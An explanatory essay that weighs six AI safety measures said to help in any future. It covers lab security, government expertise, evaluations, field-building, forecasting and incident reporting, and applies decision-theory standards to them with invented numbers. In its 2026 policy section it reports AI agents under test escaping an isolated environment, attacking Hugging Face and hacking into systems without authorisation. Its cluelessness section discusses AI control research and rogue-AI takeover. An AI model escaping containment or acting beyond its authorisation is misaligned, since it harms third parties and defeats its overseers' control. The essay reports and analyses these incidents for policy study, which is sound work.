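# Which AI safety measures are robustly positive? Six proposals and the objections to them

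## Six proposals said to help in almost any future

AI safety measures are steps that companies, governments and private groups take to lower the risk of serious harm from artificial intelligence. People dispute most of them because they disagree about how soon very powerful systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be. Six proposals have a reputation for avoiding this dispute, because supporters say they help whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or the most dangerous one ever built. The six are stronger security at AI developers, technical expertise inside government, better evaluations of AI models, training people for safety work, forecasting AI progress, and reporting incidents to authorities while disclosing safety plans to the public.

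*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay by two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, makes the most developed case for measures of this kind. It covers four of the six proposals, and the case for the other two, training and forecasting, comes mostly from other sources.

### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training is a very large computation that adjusts a huge set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training, and can ignore the developer's limits on its use. Developers increasingly run their models as agents, which work through long tasks by themselves with software tools and often an internet connection.

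An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A capability test might check whether a model can find and exploit a security flaw in software. A test of tendencies might check whether the model follows its instructions even when breaking them would finish the job faster. Developers evaluate their own models, and independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research evaluate them too. So do two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which sometimes test a model together before its release.

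A safety framework is a written plan in which a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Companies began writing these plans voluntarily, and some American states now require them.

### The six proposals

Security at AI developers means keeping model weights, and the research methods behind them, away from criminals, disloyal employees and foreign intelligence services. The companies do most of this work, but governments can write the standards and, as Winter and Bullock suggest, make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts. A developer can keep a dangerous model out of use only if no one has stolen it. Even people who think the dangers are exaggerated have a reason to support security, because the models are expensive to develop.

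Building technical expertise inside government would mainly mean recruiting more people who understand how AI systems work, paying them better and appointing them faster. Winter and Bullock also propose a "reserve corps" of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. Britain already gives AISI roughly ten times the money that CAISI receives, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little. Officials will have to make decisions about AI in any future, even if they decide not to intervene, and informed officials should decide better.

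One proposal is for developers, testing institutes and independent groups to run more and better evaluations of AI systems. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for this in an interview with Wiblin and Harris, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023). He said that whatever risk people worry about, they should be able to agree on measuring it before anyone unknowingly releases a system that poses it.

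Non-profit groups run courses, fellowships and events to bring people into AI safety work, an activity usually called field-building. One small example is BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Club*, an online discussion group whose organisers say they are "building the workforce needed to safely navigate AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do). Research, testing and regulation all need skilled people, so training more of them seems worthwhile whichever danger turns out to matter.

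Forecasters estimate when AI systems will reach particular abilities, and collect the measurements that would show where progress is heading. Knowing this earlier should help people prepare for fast progress, or spare them the preparation if progress is slow. This proposal is in slight tension with Radical Optionality, since Winter and Bullock favour flexible institutions because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. They admit that their own advice also depends on some prediction.

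The last proposal combines incident reporting with a transparency mandate. Incident reporting requires a developer to tell an authority about any harm or near miss involving an AI system, and a transparency mandate requires it to publish safety information. Winter and Bullock want both because a confidential report can include trade secrets and sensitive technical detail, while publication lets academics and civil society groups check the company's account. Officials and the public can't respond to an event they never hear about, whether the danger is mild or grave.

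### From Karnofsky's playbook to Radical Optionality

Karnofsky assembled a similar list in 2023. He called it a playbook rather than a plan because each part could do some good even if the others went badly. Wiblin and Harris summarise its four parts as alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security. The present six proposals also include information security, and they cover standards and monitoring under evaluations and reporting.

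The careful company has understandably dropped out. Karnofsky had included it in his list, but he called it "a tough one" and found it hard to judge whether its total effect would be good or bad. Such a company could pay for safety research and set an example to its competitors, but it could also chase profit and leave everybody less time to work out what was happening. Karnofsky also reminded listeners that he was married to the president of Anthropic.

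Other groups have adopted the general aim but not the same list of proposals. *Recommendations*, from the University of Cambridge research programme AI:FAR, describes a search for actions "likely to be robustly beneficial" across a range of futures. Its suggestions include keeping machine learning out of nuclear weapons systems and setting norms for publishing research.

Winter and Bullock made the idea into a strategy for governments. Their advice is to avoid heavy regulation for now, and meanwhile to build the staff, the flow of information and the legal powers that a government would need if regulation became necessary. "Optionality" is their word for keeping those choices open. They start from four assumptions:

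1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as farming or industry did.
2. Nobody knows with any confidence what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably come under some government oversight.
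4. Capable institutions take years to build, so a government cannot afford to wait until the technology exists.

They don't defend the first assumption, though a weak version of it would suffice. When Bullock (2026) restated the case in July, he extended the period to about 15 years and said that even a small chance was enough.

The essay uses its third assumption to answer people who would leave AI to the market. If rules are coming anyway, an unprepared government will write them late and badly. It uses the second to answer people who want strict rules now, arguing that lawmakers who regulate a technology before they understand it tend to get the rules wrong. Its example is the American home audio recording law of 1992, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately.

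The essay's claim about cost is bolder than its claim that governments should be prepared, which many people would accept. Winter and Bullock hold that their measures would place only negligible burdens on AI companies and have a negligible effect on innovation, so taxpayers would bear nearly the whole cost. Their most concrete evidence is a reporting rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details but did not object to the idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. The example is fair evidence about one unusually light measure, but not about all the others. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that audits would cost companies somewhat more and that forcing companies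 to publish trade secrets would hinder innovation.

The authors assume that the measures would do almost no harm to innovation, and conclude that almost no amount of public money, staff time or political goodwill would be too much to spend on them. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of wasting its budget, they reason, a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

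Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of working. On average, it breaks even if success is worth $20 billion. It repays its cost a thousandfold if success is worth $20 trillion, which is not an absurd figure for something on the scale of the industrial revolution. But this calculation assumes that the programme does no harm if it fails. If there is also a 5% chance of harm as large as the hoped-for benefit, the expected gain falls to zero, and the government has still spent its billion. When the stakes are this large, even a small chance of harm matters far more than the money spent.

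Winter and Bullock know this, so they tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures and limit their spending advice to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. Their argument for spending therefore depends on a judgment about each measure that has to be made on other grounds.

### Why opponents agree on them

The most striking agreement so far is between two camps that published rival forecasts in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes AI systems taking over AI research and transforming the world within years. *AI as Normal Technology* forecasts that AI will spread gradually through the economy, more like electricity or the internet. That November the two camps wrote a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

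The two camps still disagreed about the long run. In the Asterisk magazine essay, the three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Yet both camps wanted independent audits, published safety measures, quick sharing of information about incidents, and governments with the expertise to follow the industry. They also said they were working together on metrics that would show early which of the two futures was arriving. They described many such actions as "sensible in any possible future world". Their list does not include protecting model weights or training safety workers.

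These measures appeal to people partly because they mostly gather information or build skill, which postpones more contentious decisions. A legislator can vote for a reporting rule without deciding whether AI development should slow down. Supporters may also back the same rule because they expect opposite results from it, and they cannot all be right. Someone who expects explosive progress can hope that the reports will alarm the government in time, while someone who expects gradual progress can hope that they will calm it.

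Bullock claims that the approach is better than the status quo under most worldviews. He argues that people who want strict regulation should see it as too little but better than nothing. He is more careful about libertarians, who may fear that a government with new regulatory tools will look for excuses to use them, and he concedes that he cannot promise it won't.

The overlap may extend to Congress. After the midterm elections of November 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin guessed in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that some measures already popular in both parties could win 70 or more of the 100 Senate votes. His leading example was a law making companies fix the security weaknesses that expose their model weights to theft. He was less sure about mandatory incident reporting. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House.

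Events in 2026 have moved these ideas towards law. In July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. California sued the company on November 16. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing, while OpenAI replies that California is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have also found their systems hacking into places without authorisation. OpenAI paused frontier training in August, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), and again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on October 1, and before the end of that month it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised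 activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Federal policy still relies largely on voluntary commitments, but the states have gone further. *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, by Tam, sets out that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, that New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and that Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. On November 18 California's governor released an expert panel's proposals to cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours, license auditors and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

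Wide support makes a measure easier to pass, but it is poor evidence that the measure works. People may support a proposal because someone has shown that it lowers risk, or because nobody has looked very hard for ways it could raise risk. Winter and Bullock judge it quite unlikely that a government's skill at testing models would contribute to a bad outcome. They may well be right, but they are giving a judgment rather than a finding, and the Hugging Face attack began during a test. Bullock also compares the proposals with the status quo, which is too easy a standard. A researcher who joins a government institute leaves some other job undone, so a fair baseline has to include what the same people and money would otherwise have achieved. It is unclear whether all six proposals have been shown to help by that standard, or have only not yet been shown to do harm.

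## What it means for an action to be no-regret or robustly good

Someone who calls a measure "no-regret" or "robustly good" might mean that it never does harm, or only that it helps on average. There are several possible meanings between these two, and a measure can meet one definition but not another. The phrase "no regrets" became popular in debates about climate change, where it had a fairly narrow meaning.

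### "No regrets" in climate policy

At the start of 1989, there was little disagreement that the earth would warm, but much about when and where. James Baker, the new American secretary of state, told a meeting of the United Nations' climate science body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), that governments probably should not wait for certainty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel*, he also said the first steps should be worth taking on their own merits. Energy efficiency was the obvious example because it would reduce oil imports as well as carbon dioxide emissions. Bert Bolin, who chaired the panel, warned that efficiency would not be enough by itself.

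The administration of George H. W. Bush made this into a principle. In *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a history of the 1992 climate treaty, US Environmental Protection Agency officials Hecht and Tirpak say that the United States wanted governments to follow a "no regrets" policy, meaning programmes "useful in their own right". It also wanted all commitments to be voluntary and refused binding emissions targets. So the phrase justified some action and also helped justify doing no more. *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applied the phrase to deregulation. The institute wanted to remove government rules that discouraged cleaner technology, and argued that this would be worthwhile even if climate change posed no threat.

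The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, part of its 2001 assessment, defines the term more exactly. A way of cutting emissions is no-regrets if its other benefits exceed its cost. By convention, analysts leave out the benefit of avoiding climate damage. If insulating a building costs $100 and saves $120 of fuel, the owner gains $20 even if warming turns out to be harmless.

Whether no-regrets options exist depends heavily on the baseline. The IPCC explains that studies of particular technologies usually assume that the economy wastes energy, so they find cheap ways to save it. Models of the whole economy tend to assume that it already runs efficiently, so every cut in emissions costs something. A no-regrets option can exist only where a market or institution is failing, because otherwise somebody would already have taken it. Similarly, if better security would pay for itself at AI developers, supporters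 need to explain why the developers haven't already bought it, though there may be a good explanation. The IPCC adds that most costing studies left out some of the side effects and some of the expense of implementing a policy.

Another difficulty is that a measure against AI risk can increase the risk it targets, so it isn't enough to show that the measure would be worth having in a future where AI is harmless. Climate measures mostly didn't have this problem. Insulating a building might waste money, but it wouldn't make the planet warmer, so analysts knew the direction of the effect and argued about the cost.

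### Five standards

All five standards compare actions across scenarios, which are different ways the world might turn out. Let V(a, s) be the value of action a in scenario s, and let b be the baseline, meaning what would happen without the action.

The strictest standard is dominance over the baseline. An action dominates the baseline if it never does worse and sometimes does better:

V(a, s) − V(b, s) ≥ 0 in every scenario s, and > 0 in at least one.

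This is the strict meaning of a no-regret action. It is attractive because people can apply it without agreeing on probabilities, as long as they agree on the scenarios and on whether the action helps or hurts in each. But the standard is very hard to meet, because anything that costs money loses a little in a scenario where nobody needs it. Insulation meets it because the fuel savings cover the cost.

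Minimax regret has a similar name but is a different test. The regret of an action in a scenario is how far it falls short of the best action available there:

R(a, s) = [highest V(a′, s) among all available actions a′] − V(a, s).

Under minimax regret, the decision-maker chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is measured against the best action, not the baseline, so a no-regret action can still have high regret. If one programme gains 1 point in every scenario and a rival gains 5, the weaker programme dominates doing nothing but has a regret of 4 in every scenario. The probability of the worst case doesn't affect the choice either, so a one-in-a-million disaster counts as much as a probable one unless someone excludes it from the list of scenarios.

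Robust satisficing comes from research on what its practitioners call deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed the approach at the research organisation RAND, and set it out in a 2003 study. Deep uncertainty exists when analysts do not know, or the people deciding cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible outcomes are, or how good or bad those outcomes would be. Disputes about AI risk involve all of these. To satisfice is to settle for an option that is good enough. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend looking for the option that gives a good enough result under the widest set of circumstances. If t is the lowest acceptable value, the rule is:

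choose the action a for which V(a, s) ≥ t in as many scenarios as possible.

An analyst can also define "good enough" as low regret. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) illustrates this with Robalino and Lempert's study of whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-saving technology. Robalino and Lempert built a computer model of an economy and chose 1,611 plausible combinations of the uncertain quantities. They then narrowed these quantities to the five that mattered most to the decision, and compared the regret of a tax, a subsidy and a mixture of the two in each scenario. The mixture could do better than the tax alone if buyers had different preferences, and if the new technology either brought increasing returns as it spread or became better understood as people adopted it. Knowing these conditions is more useful to governments than being told that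 the mixture is best.

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad ask why anyone should count the scenarios where a policy is good enough instead of those where it is the best. They answer by comparing the scenarios, or the probability assignments an analyst takes seriously, to voters. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixed policy and 40% prefer a tax, so the mixed policy wins. If there are instead two mixed policies, one with a larger subsidy, and their supporters divide evenly, each gets 30% and the tax wins with 40%, although most voters still prefer a mixture. This is less likely to happen if people vote for every option they find acceptable, and robust satisficing counts scenarios in the same way.

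As far as Mogensen and Thorstad can tell, the RAND researchers never explain how small a regret has to be to count as small, so users must choose their own threshold. They also object that to say a policy works in "most" scenarios, an analyst has to decide how much each scenario counts. Giving them all equal weight looks very much like treating them as equally likely, which people who reject probabilities were trying to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad think an analyst who counts probability assignments may be able to answer this objection, since these need not be rival guesses of which exactly one is correct. They find it harder to answer when the analyst counts scenarios, because exactly one of those will come true.

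Positive expected value is the most familiar standard. If p(s) is the probability of scenario s, an action passes when

the sum over all scenarios of p(s) × [V(a, s) − V(b, s)] > 0.

An action can pass an expected-value test even if it does serious harm in some futures, because a large gain in one scenario can make up for a loss in another. The result is only as reliable as the probabilities assigned to the scenarios, which for questions about AI are usually somebody's judgment.

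Positive expected value under every assignment in a set deals with some of this dependence. The analyst collects all the probability assignments that a reasonable person might hold, calls the set P, and requires that

the sum over all scenarios of p(s) × [V(a, s) − V(b, s)] > 0 for every p in P.

An action that passes this test is robustly positive. How strict the test is depends on which probability assignments P contains. If P contains only one, the test is ordinary expected value. If P contains every conceivable assignment, including one that makes the worst scenario certain, the test is at least as strict as dominance. Calling a measure robustly positive therefore means little unless the speaker says which probabilities count as reasonable. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can assign meaningful probabilities to such questions. If they are right, P has no clear boundary.

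A measure that fails this last test may still be a good idea. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss a rule that permits an action only if it is the best option under every probability assignment in the set. In the carbon tax case, this rule would presumably forbid every policy, because each looks worse than some other policy under at least one assignment. Doing nothing can fail in the same way. When neither a measure nor its baseline is better under every assignment, reasonable people can disagree about whether to go ahead.

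### A security measure with invented numbers

Suppose a government is considering a rule that would make AI developers protect their model weights much better. There are three scenarios. In the first, the rule stops thieves who would otherwise have stolen a dangerous model. In the second, no dangerous theft would have happened even without the rule. In the third, the rule sets off a race in which developers or states cut back on safety to be first. Assume for now that stronger security could have this effect. The values below are invented, and each counts all the rule's effects in its scenario, good and bad.

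| Scenario | Value of the rule | Value of doing nothing | Regret of the rule | Regret of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous theft would have happened | +6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| No dangerous theft would have happened | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The rule sets off a race | −10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Doing nothing is the baseline, so it scores 0 in every case, even when a theft occurs. The harm of the theft is counted in the 6 points that the rule gains by preventing it.

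The rule fails dominance because it does worse than doing nothing in two scenarios. In one, it loses half a point because the security it requires turns out to be unnecessary. Supporters might answer that the same security also protects a company's commercial secrets. If that benefit is worth at least half a point, the rule does worse than doing nothing only in the race scenario. But there it loses 10 points, which a benefit of that size could not offset.

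Now give the scenarios probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, in the order of the table. The expected value is

0.4 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × (−10) = 2.4 − 0.25 − 1 = +1.15.

Someone more worried about a race might choose 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25:

0.4 × 6 + 0.35 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × (−10) = 2.4 − 0.175 − 2.5 = −0.275.

These two people agree about how likely a theft is, and about how good or bad each outcome would be. They disagree only about how to divide the remaining 60%, and that is enough to change the sign. If the probability of theft stays at 0.4 and r is the probability of a race, the probability of the quiet scenario is 0.6 − r, and the expected value simplifies to

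2.1 − 9.5r.

This reaches zero when r is about 0.22. The threshold is lower when theft is less likely. At a theft probability of 0.3, the rule stops being worthwhile once the chance of a race passes about 0.15.

With the chance of theft still at 0.4, the rule is robustly positive if reasonable estimates of the chance of a race run from 0.05 to 0.20, because its expected value then lies between +1.625 and +0.2. If the upper limit is 0.25 instead, the rule fails. The label in this example therefore depends on a difference of five percentage points, and it seems unlikely that anyone could estimate the chance of a race that precisely.

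Minimax regret gives a clearer answer, though perhaps not a better one. The largest possible regret is 10 from adopting the rule and 6 from doing nothing, so a decision-maker who follows minimax regret does nothing. They would make the same choice even if the chance of a race were one in a million. They would adopt the rule if preventing a theft were worth 11 points instead of 6, even if theft were just as improbable.

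To apply robust satisficing, suppose that a regret of 1 or less is acceptable. The rule is acceptable in the theft and quiet scenarios, and doing nothing is acceptable in the quiet and race scenarios, so they tie. But an analyst could reasonably split the theft scenario into theft by criminals and theft by a foreign state. If the rule gains 6 points in both, it is acceptable in three scenarios out of four, while doing nothing is still acceptable in two. The rule looks better only because the analyst described one possibility in more detail, which is the problem with counting scenarios that Mogensen and Thorstad identified.

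### Harmless, variable and conditional measures

A measure whose worst outcome is wasted money can still be a worse choice than another use of that money. Suppose a foundation can fund only one project. A forecasting project would gain 2 points if AI progress is fast and nothing if it is slow, so it is a no-regret action compared with leaving the money unspent. A security project with the same budget would gain 1 point either way. Compared with the security project, the forecasting project is 1 point better if progress is fast and 1 point worse if it is slow, so the foundation should choose it only if fast progress is more likely than not. The same reasoning applies to skilled people, who are often harder to find than money.

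Other measures do well on average, but their value depends heavily on their design. For example, a law on incident reporting might gain 4 points if well written and lose 6 if badly written. With a 70% chance of a good version, its expected value is +1. An adviser who controls the wording can expect the full 4 points, but one who hands the idea to a legislature gets whichever version passes. People who say that incident reporting is robustly good may mean that a good version exists, that the likely version is good, or that every version is good. The third claim is false in this example, and a legislator learns very little from the first about how to vote on an actual bill.

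Some measures work only if other people adopt them too. Suppose a developer delays its models for extra testing. If its competitors do the same, the gain is 8 points, but if they carry on as before, the developer loses 2 points through lost customers and influence. If the others follow with probability q, the expected value is 8q − 2(1 − q), or 10q − 2, which is positive when q is above 0.2. The developer could avoid most of the loss by promising to delay only if its competitors do. If making the promise did no harm in itself and everyone kept to it, the developer would gain 8 points or lose nothing, so the promise would be no-regret even though an unconditional delay would not. In practice the developer would need some way to check that the others had delayed.

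### Four questions to ask about a proposal

Invented numbers can show how a verdict depends on its assumptions, but real proposals rarely come with numbers. To find the assumptions that matter most, we can ask what baseline a proposal is compared with, at what scale it would be carried out, who would control it, and whether it could be undone.

The baseline should include what people would have done anyway, as well as the next best use of the resources. If developers were already going to make half the security improvements that a rule requires, only the other half counts as a benefit of the rule. The rule may still cause a race, however, if its announcement, rather than the improvements, alarms a rival.

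Scale matters because an action's benefits and harms may grow at different rates. Ten times as much security might stop only twice as many thefts while making a rival government far more suspicious. Conversely, a small programme might achieve nothing until it has enough staff to do its job. A pilot project's success is therefore weak evidence for a national version, and the claim that more is better needs its own support.

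Whether a measure is good also depends on who runs it. Whoever wins the next election will inherit the reporting system or team of experts that current officials build, so supporters should ask whether the measure would still be good if people they distrust ran it. If not, its expected value depends partly on the chance that such people take over.

Whether a government can undo a measure can change the verdict on it. In the security example, suppose officials could spot the early signs of a race and relax the rule in time, cutting the loss in that scenario from 10 points to 3. With the more pessimistic probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the expected value rises from −0.275 to +1.475. If the chance of theft stays at 0.4, the expected value is never negative, however the remaining 60% is divided. The largest regret from the rule falls to 3, so adopting it now minimises the maximum regret,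 although it still fails dominance.

The RAND study came to rely on the same kind of flexibility. Lempert, Popper and Bankes tested policies for sustainable development in many simulated futures, and rejected several before they found a promising one. That policy set environmental targets for the next ten years and was adjusted every year to meet them, within limits on cost. It did well compared with the alternatives under four sets of values. The researchers then asked colleagues to imagine surprises that might make it fail, and tested it against those too.

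Not every measure is as easy to adjust. Repealing a reporting rule doesn't make published information secret again, and a rival that has started a race may not stop when the government repeals the rule that provoked it.

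## Whether any action can be known to do more good than harm

Comparing actions across scenarios requires a list of scenarios, and some sceptics think any list of AI scenarios will leave out most of what matters. If they are right, nobody can know that a measure against AI risk, or any other action, is robustly positive when all its effects are counted.

### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarises a detailed version of this argument. He addresses impartial altruists, who care equally about everyone their actions might affect, however distant in space or time. The argument has four steps:

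1. What matters to an impartial altruist is the total of an action's effects, and distant effects could make up most of that total.
2. People know those effects only in outline, and many possible effects have never occurred to them.
3. The effects they have thought of may be a biased sample.
4. Their evidence therefore fits many different probability assignments, some of which favour acting and some of which don't.

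DiGiovanni concludes that, on balance, impartial altruists have no more reason to choose one action than any other.

DiGiovanni first argues that we can't treat it as obvious that preventing an AI disaster is good. He wants a reason to expect that we would still think so if we could list and weigh every possible consequence, though he doesn't demand an exact calculation.

The second step covers two kinds of ignorance. An outcome such as "AI takes over" includes worlds of enormously different value, depending on what the AI systems do with their power. There are also outcomes that nobody has imagined.

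The third step makes it hard to allow for considerations that people have missed. Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of AI systems, then realises that public sympathy for AI could help dangerous systems gain power. That is a reason to doubt the campaign, and perhaps a sign that it has other downsides the campaigner hasn't noticed. To estimate how serious those might be, the campaigner would need to know which considerations people tend to notice and which they miss. People mostly notice what interests them and what their friends discuss.

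Finally, DiGiovanni applies the test for a robustly positive action. He thinks reasonable probability assignments vary so widely here that practically no comparison passes it.

### AI control as an example

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, tries this out on AI control, which is research into keeping AI systems from doing serious damage even if their aims conflict with ours. He supposes that history will settle permanently into one of four futures: rule by rogue AI, rule by benevolent people, rule by malevolent people, or something else. The value of the research is the sum, over the four futures, of

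(change in the future's probability) × (value of that future).

In one version, the research lowers the probability of AI rule by 0.02. It raises the probability of benevolent rule by 0.01, malevolent rule by 0.001 and something else by 0.009. If the four futures are worth 0.7, 2.0, −0.2 and 0, in the order above, the total is

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2.0 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058.

If benevolent rule is worth only 0.2, the total falls to −0.0122, even though the research makes AI rule less likely by the same amount.

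DiGiovanni also gives a pair of cases in which the values stay fixed but the effect of the research changes. In the first, the research lowers the chance of AI rule by half a percentage point, and the total is +0.0005. In the second, it raises the chance by half a point, and the total is −0.0045. This could happen if, for example, companies became complacent once they had control measures in place.

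He calls his ranges wild guesses, so the example shows how the sign could change but not how likely that is. The first reversal also depends on valuing rule by rogue AI fairly highly. If that future is worth 0 instead of 0.7, the research produces a gain of 0.0018 even when benevolent rule is worth only 0.2. The second reversal is harder to dismiss because AI rule is already worth 0 in that case. It depends on whether the research reduces the danger it targets, which people can at least partly investigate.

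### Greaves and MacAskill's claim

DiGiovanni's target is a claim by two philosophers about how little good AI safety work could possibly do. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that effects on the far future are what matter most in many important decisions. They imagine a pessimist who expects only 100 trillion future people, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and thinks $1 billion of careful spending would cut that chance by 0.001% of its size. The benefit would be

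100 trillion × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000 lives per $1 billion,

or 0.001 lives per $100. This is less than they think the same money achieves when it buys bed nets against malaria.

Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination of beliefs unreasonable. They also doubt that a reasonable person who is undecided between several probability assignments would include any that gives such a low figure, though they admit that this second claim is less clear.

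DiGiovanni replies that Greaves and MacAskill understate how badly such work could backfire. Every number in their example is positive, so its worst case is a very small benefit. If the spending raised the risk by 0.001% of its current level, 10,000 lives would be lost. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the same proportional change would save or lose 100 million lives, so higher stakes don't settle whether the work does good or harm. Greaves and MacAskill say elsewhere in the paper that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work as likely to backfire as to succeed. That may well be true, but it is the point in dispute, and they give little argument for it.

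Greaves and MacAskill also take seriously the problem of unawareness, that we may not have thought of every relevant possibility. They suggest that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future might have spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without ever thinking of promoting science. Their solution is to add a category for everything one hasn't thought of and calculate expected value as usual. DiGiovanni objects that nothing tells us what value to give that category, so any precise number would be arbitrary.

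### Karnofsky's near-even odds

Holden Karnofsky expressed milder doubts in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview that Wiblin recorded in July 2025, when Karnofsky was working at Anthropic. Wiblin asked whether a well-defined AI safety project could be 60% likely to help, or whether the odds were more like 51/49. Karnofsky said he tended to think they were "worse than 51/49", and that the figure would approach "50+ε%", or barely above half, as people discovered more considerations. He was talking about effects over billions of years, and he did not mean that his work would probably do harm.

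Karnofsky said that even alignment research could backfire, by drawing people away from an approach that would have worked or by making them think the problem is solved. He worried more about policy, because almost anything that affects it makes control over AI either more or less centralised. Central control may help to restrain dangerous AI, but it may also help a small group seize power. He therefore put the chance of harm at close to 50% for most things that touch policy, and thought most work on AI touches it somehow.

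He was also sceptical about keeping a government's options open, because nobody knows who will be in power when the time comes to use them. This directly challenges Winter and Bullock's strategy of giving governments more options.

Karnofsky nevertheless thought AI was probably the most important problem to work on. If a project is equally likely to gain or lose 1,000 points, its expected value is zero, but if the chance of gaining is 51%, its expected value is +20 points. A small advantage in the odds can therefore be worth having when the stakes are high, provided the advantage is real.

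He also accepted that doubling all AI safety work would have better odds than a single project. Suppose that projects are the same size and have independent results, and that each has a 51% chance of helping and otherwise does harm. The chance that more projects help than hurt is then about 54% with 100 projects and about 98% with 10,000. But people in AI safety share many assumptions, so their projects could fail together. The biased sample in DiGiovanni's argument would be a shared error of this kind, and running more projects wouldn't average it out.

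### Downsides that practitioners take seriously

People who work on AI safety can name many ways their efforts might do harm. Bad regulation could increase the risk of war between great powers, and activism could turn people against AI safety. Safety research might make AI more capable, or reassure the public without making AI much safer. Critics add that the field contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. As the field grows and becomes more conventional, its members might become less honest with themselves and others. Attempts to control AI systems could also create an adversarial relationship with them.

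Other worries are about what safety work protects. Rule by the wrong people could be worse than rule by AI. If AI systems matter morally, controlling them may be a serious wrong, and saving humanity from extinction may be less valuable than it seems. Evidence about companies and governments could bear on most of the worries in the previous paragraph, but it won't settle these questions of value.

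### Whether known effects are a guide to unknown ones

The most natural reply to DiGiovanni is that people's guesses about an action's total effect are at least slightly better than chance. He answers that no one has direct evidence of this. Forecasters have a track record of predicting near-term events, but nobody has checked a prediction about the whole future.

Other critics expect the unknown effects to cancel out. Greaves and MacAskill accept this for trivial choices, such as where to go shopping. DiGiovanni rejects it for large ones, because discovering a new effect should change what people expect of the undiscovered ones. Even if the unknown effects seemed balanced before the discovery, they probably won't afterwards.

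But DiGiovanni also uses known considerations to judge unknown ones. Part of his evidence is that people trying to improve the future have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their conclusions. If past reversals are evidence of more to come, a long period without them should justify more confidence. Some reversals may also have happened because people had misjudged familiar risks. In 2011, for example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the danger of drawing attention to harmful ideas. DiGiovanni can answer that he needs only ambiguity, not a prediction that the next discovery will be bad. That seems right, but the two sides still disagree about how wide a range of probabilities is reasonable, and neither has measured it.

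In *A case for ignoring unawareness*, Crisford (2026) suggests preferring simple, robust arguments and setting the unknowns aside. DiGiovanni argues that anyone who relies on a rule of thumb must explain why it would track total consequences. A simple argument may be easier to check without being a better guide to the distant future.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* was one of 76 entries in a competition for essays criticising DiGiovanni's argument. According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), Elliott Thornley won by accepting imprecise probabilities but denying that they make every action incomparable. Suppose action A is worth +10 and action B −10 under one probability assignment, these values swap under another, and action C is worth −1 under both. C is better than B under the first assignment and better than A under the second, so neither A nor B beats it under both. But tossing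 a coin to choose between A and B is worth 0 under both assignments, which is better than C. So an impartial altruist can rule out C.

Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, admired the argument but doubted that it would guide many real choices. An action can survive because it is best under one assignment and still be terrible under another. His example was continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company.

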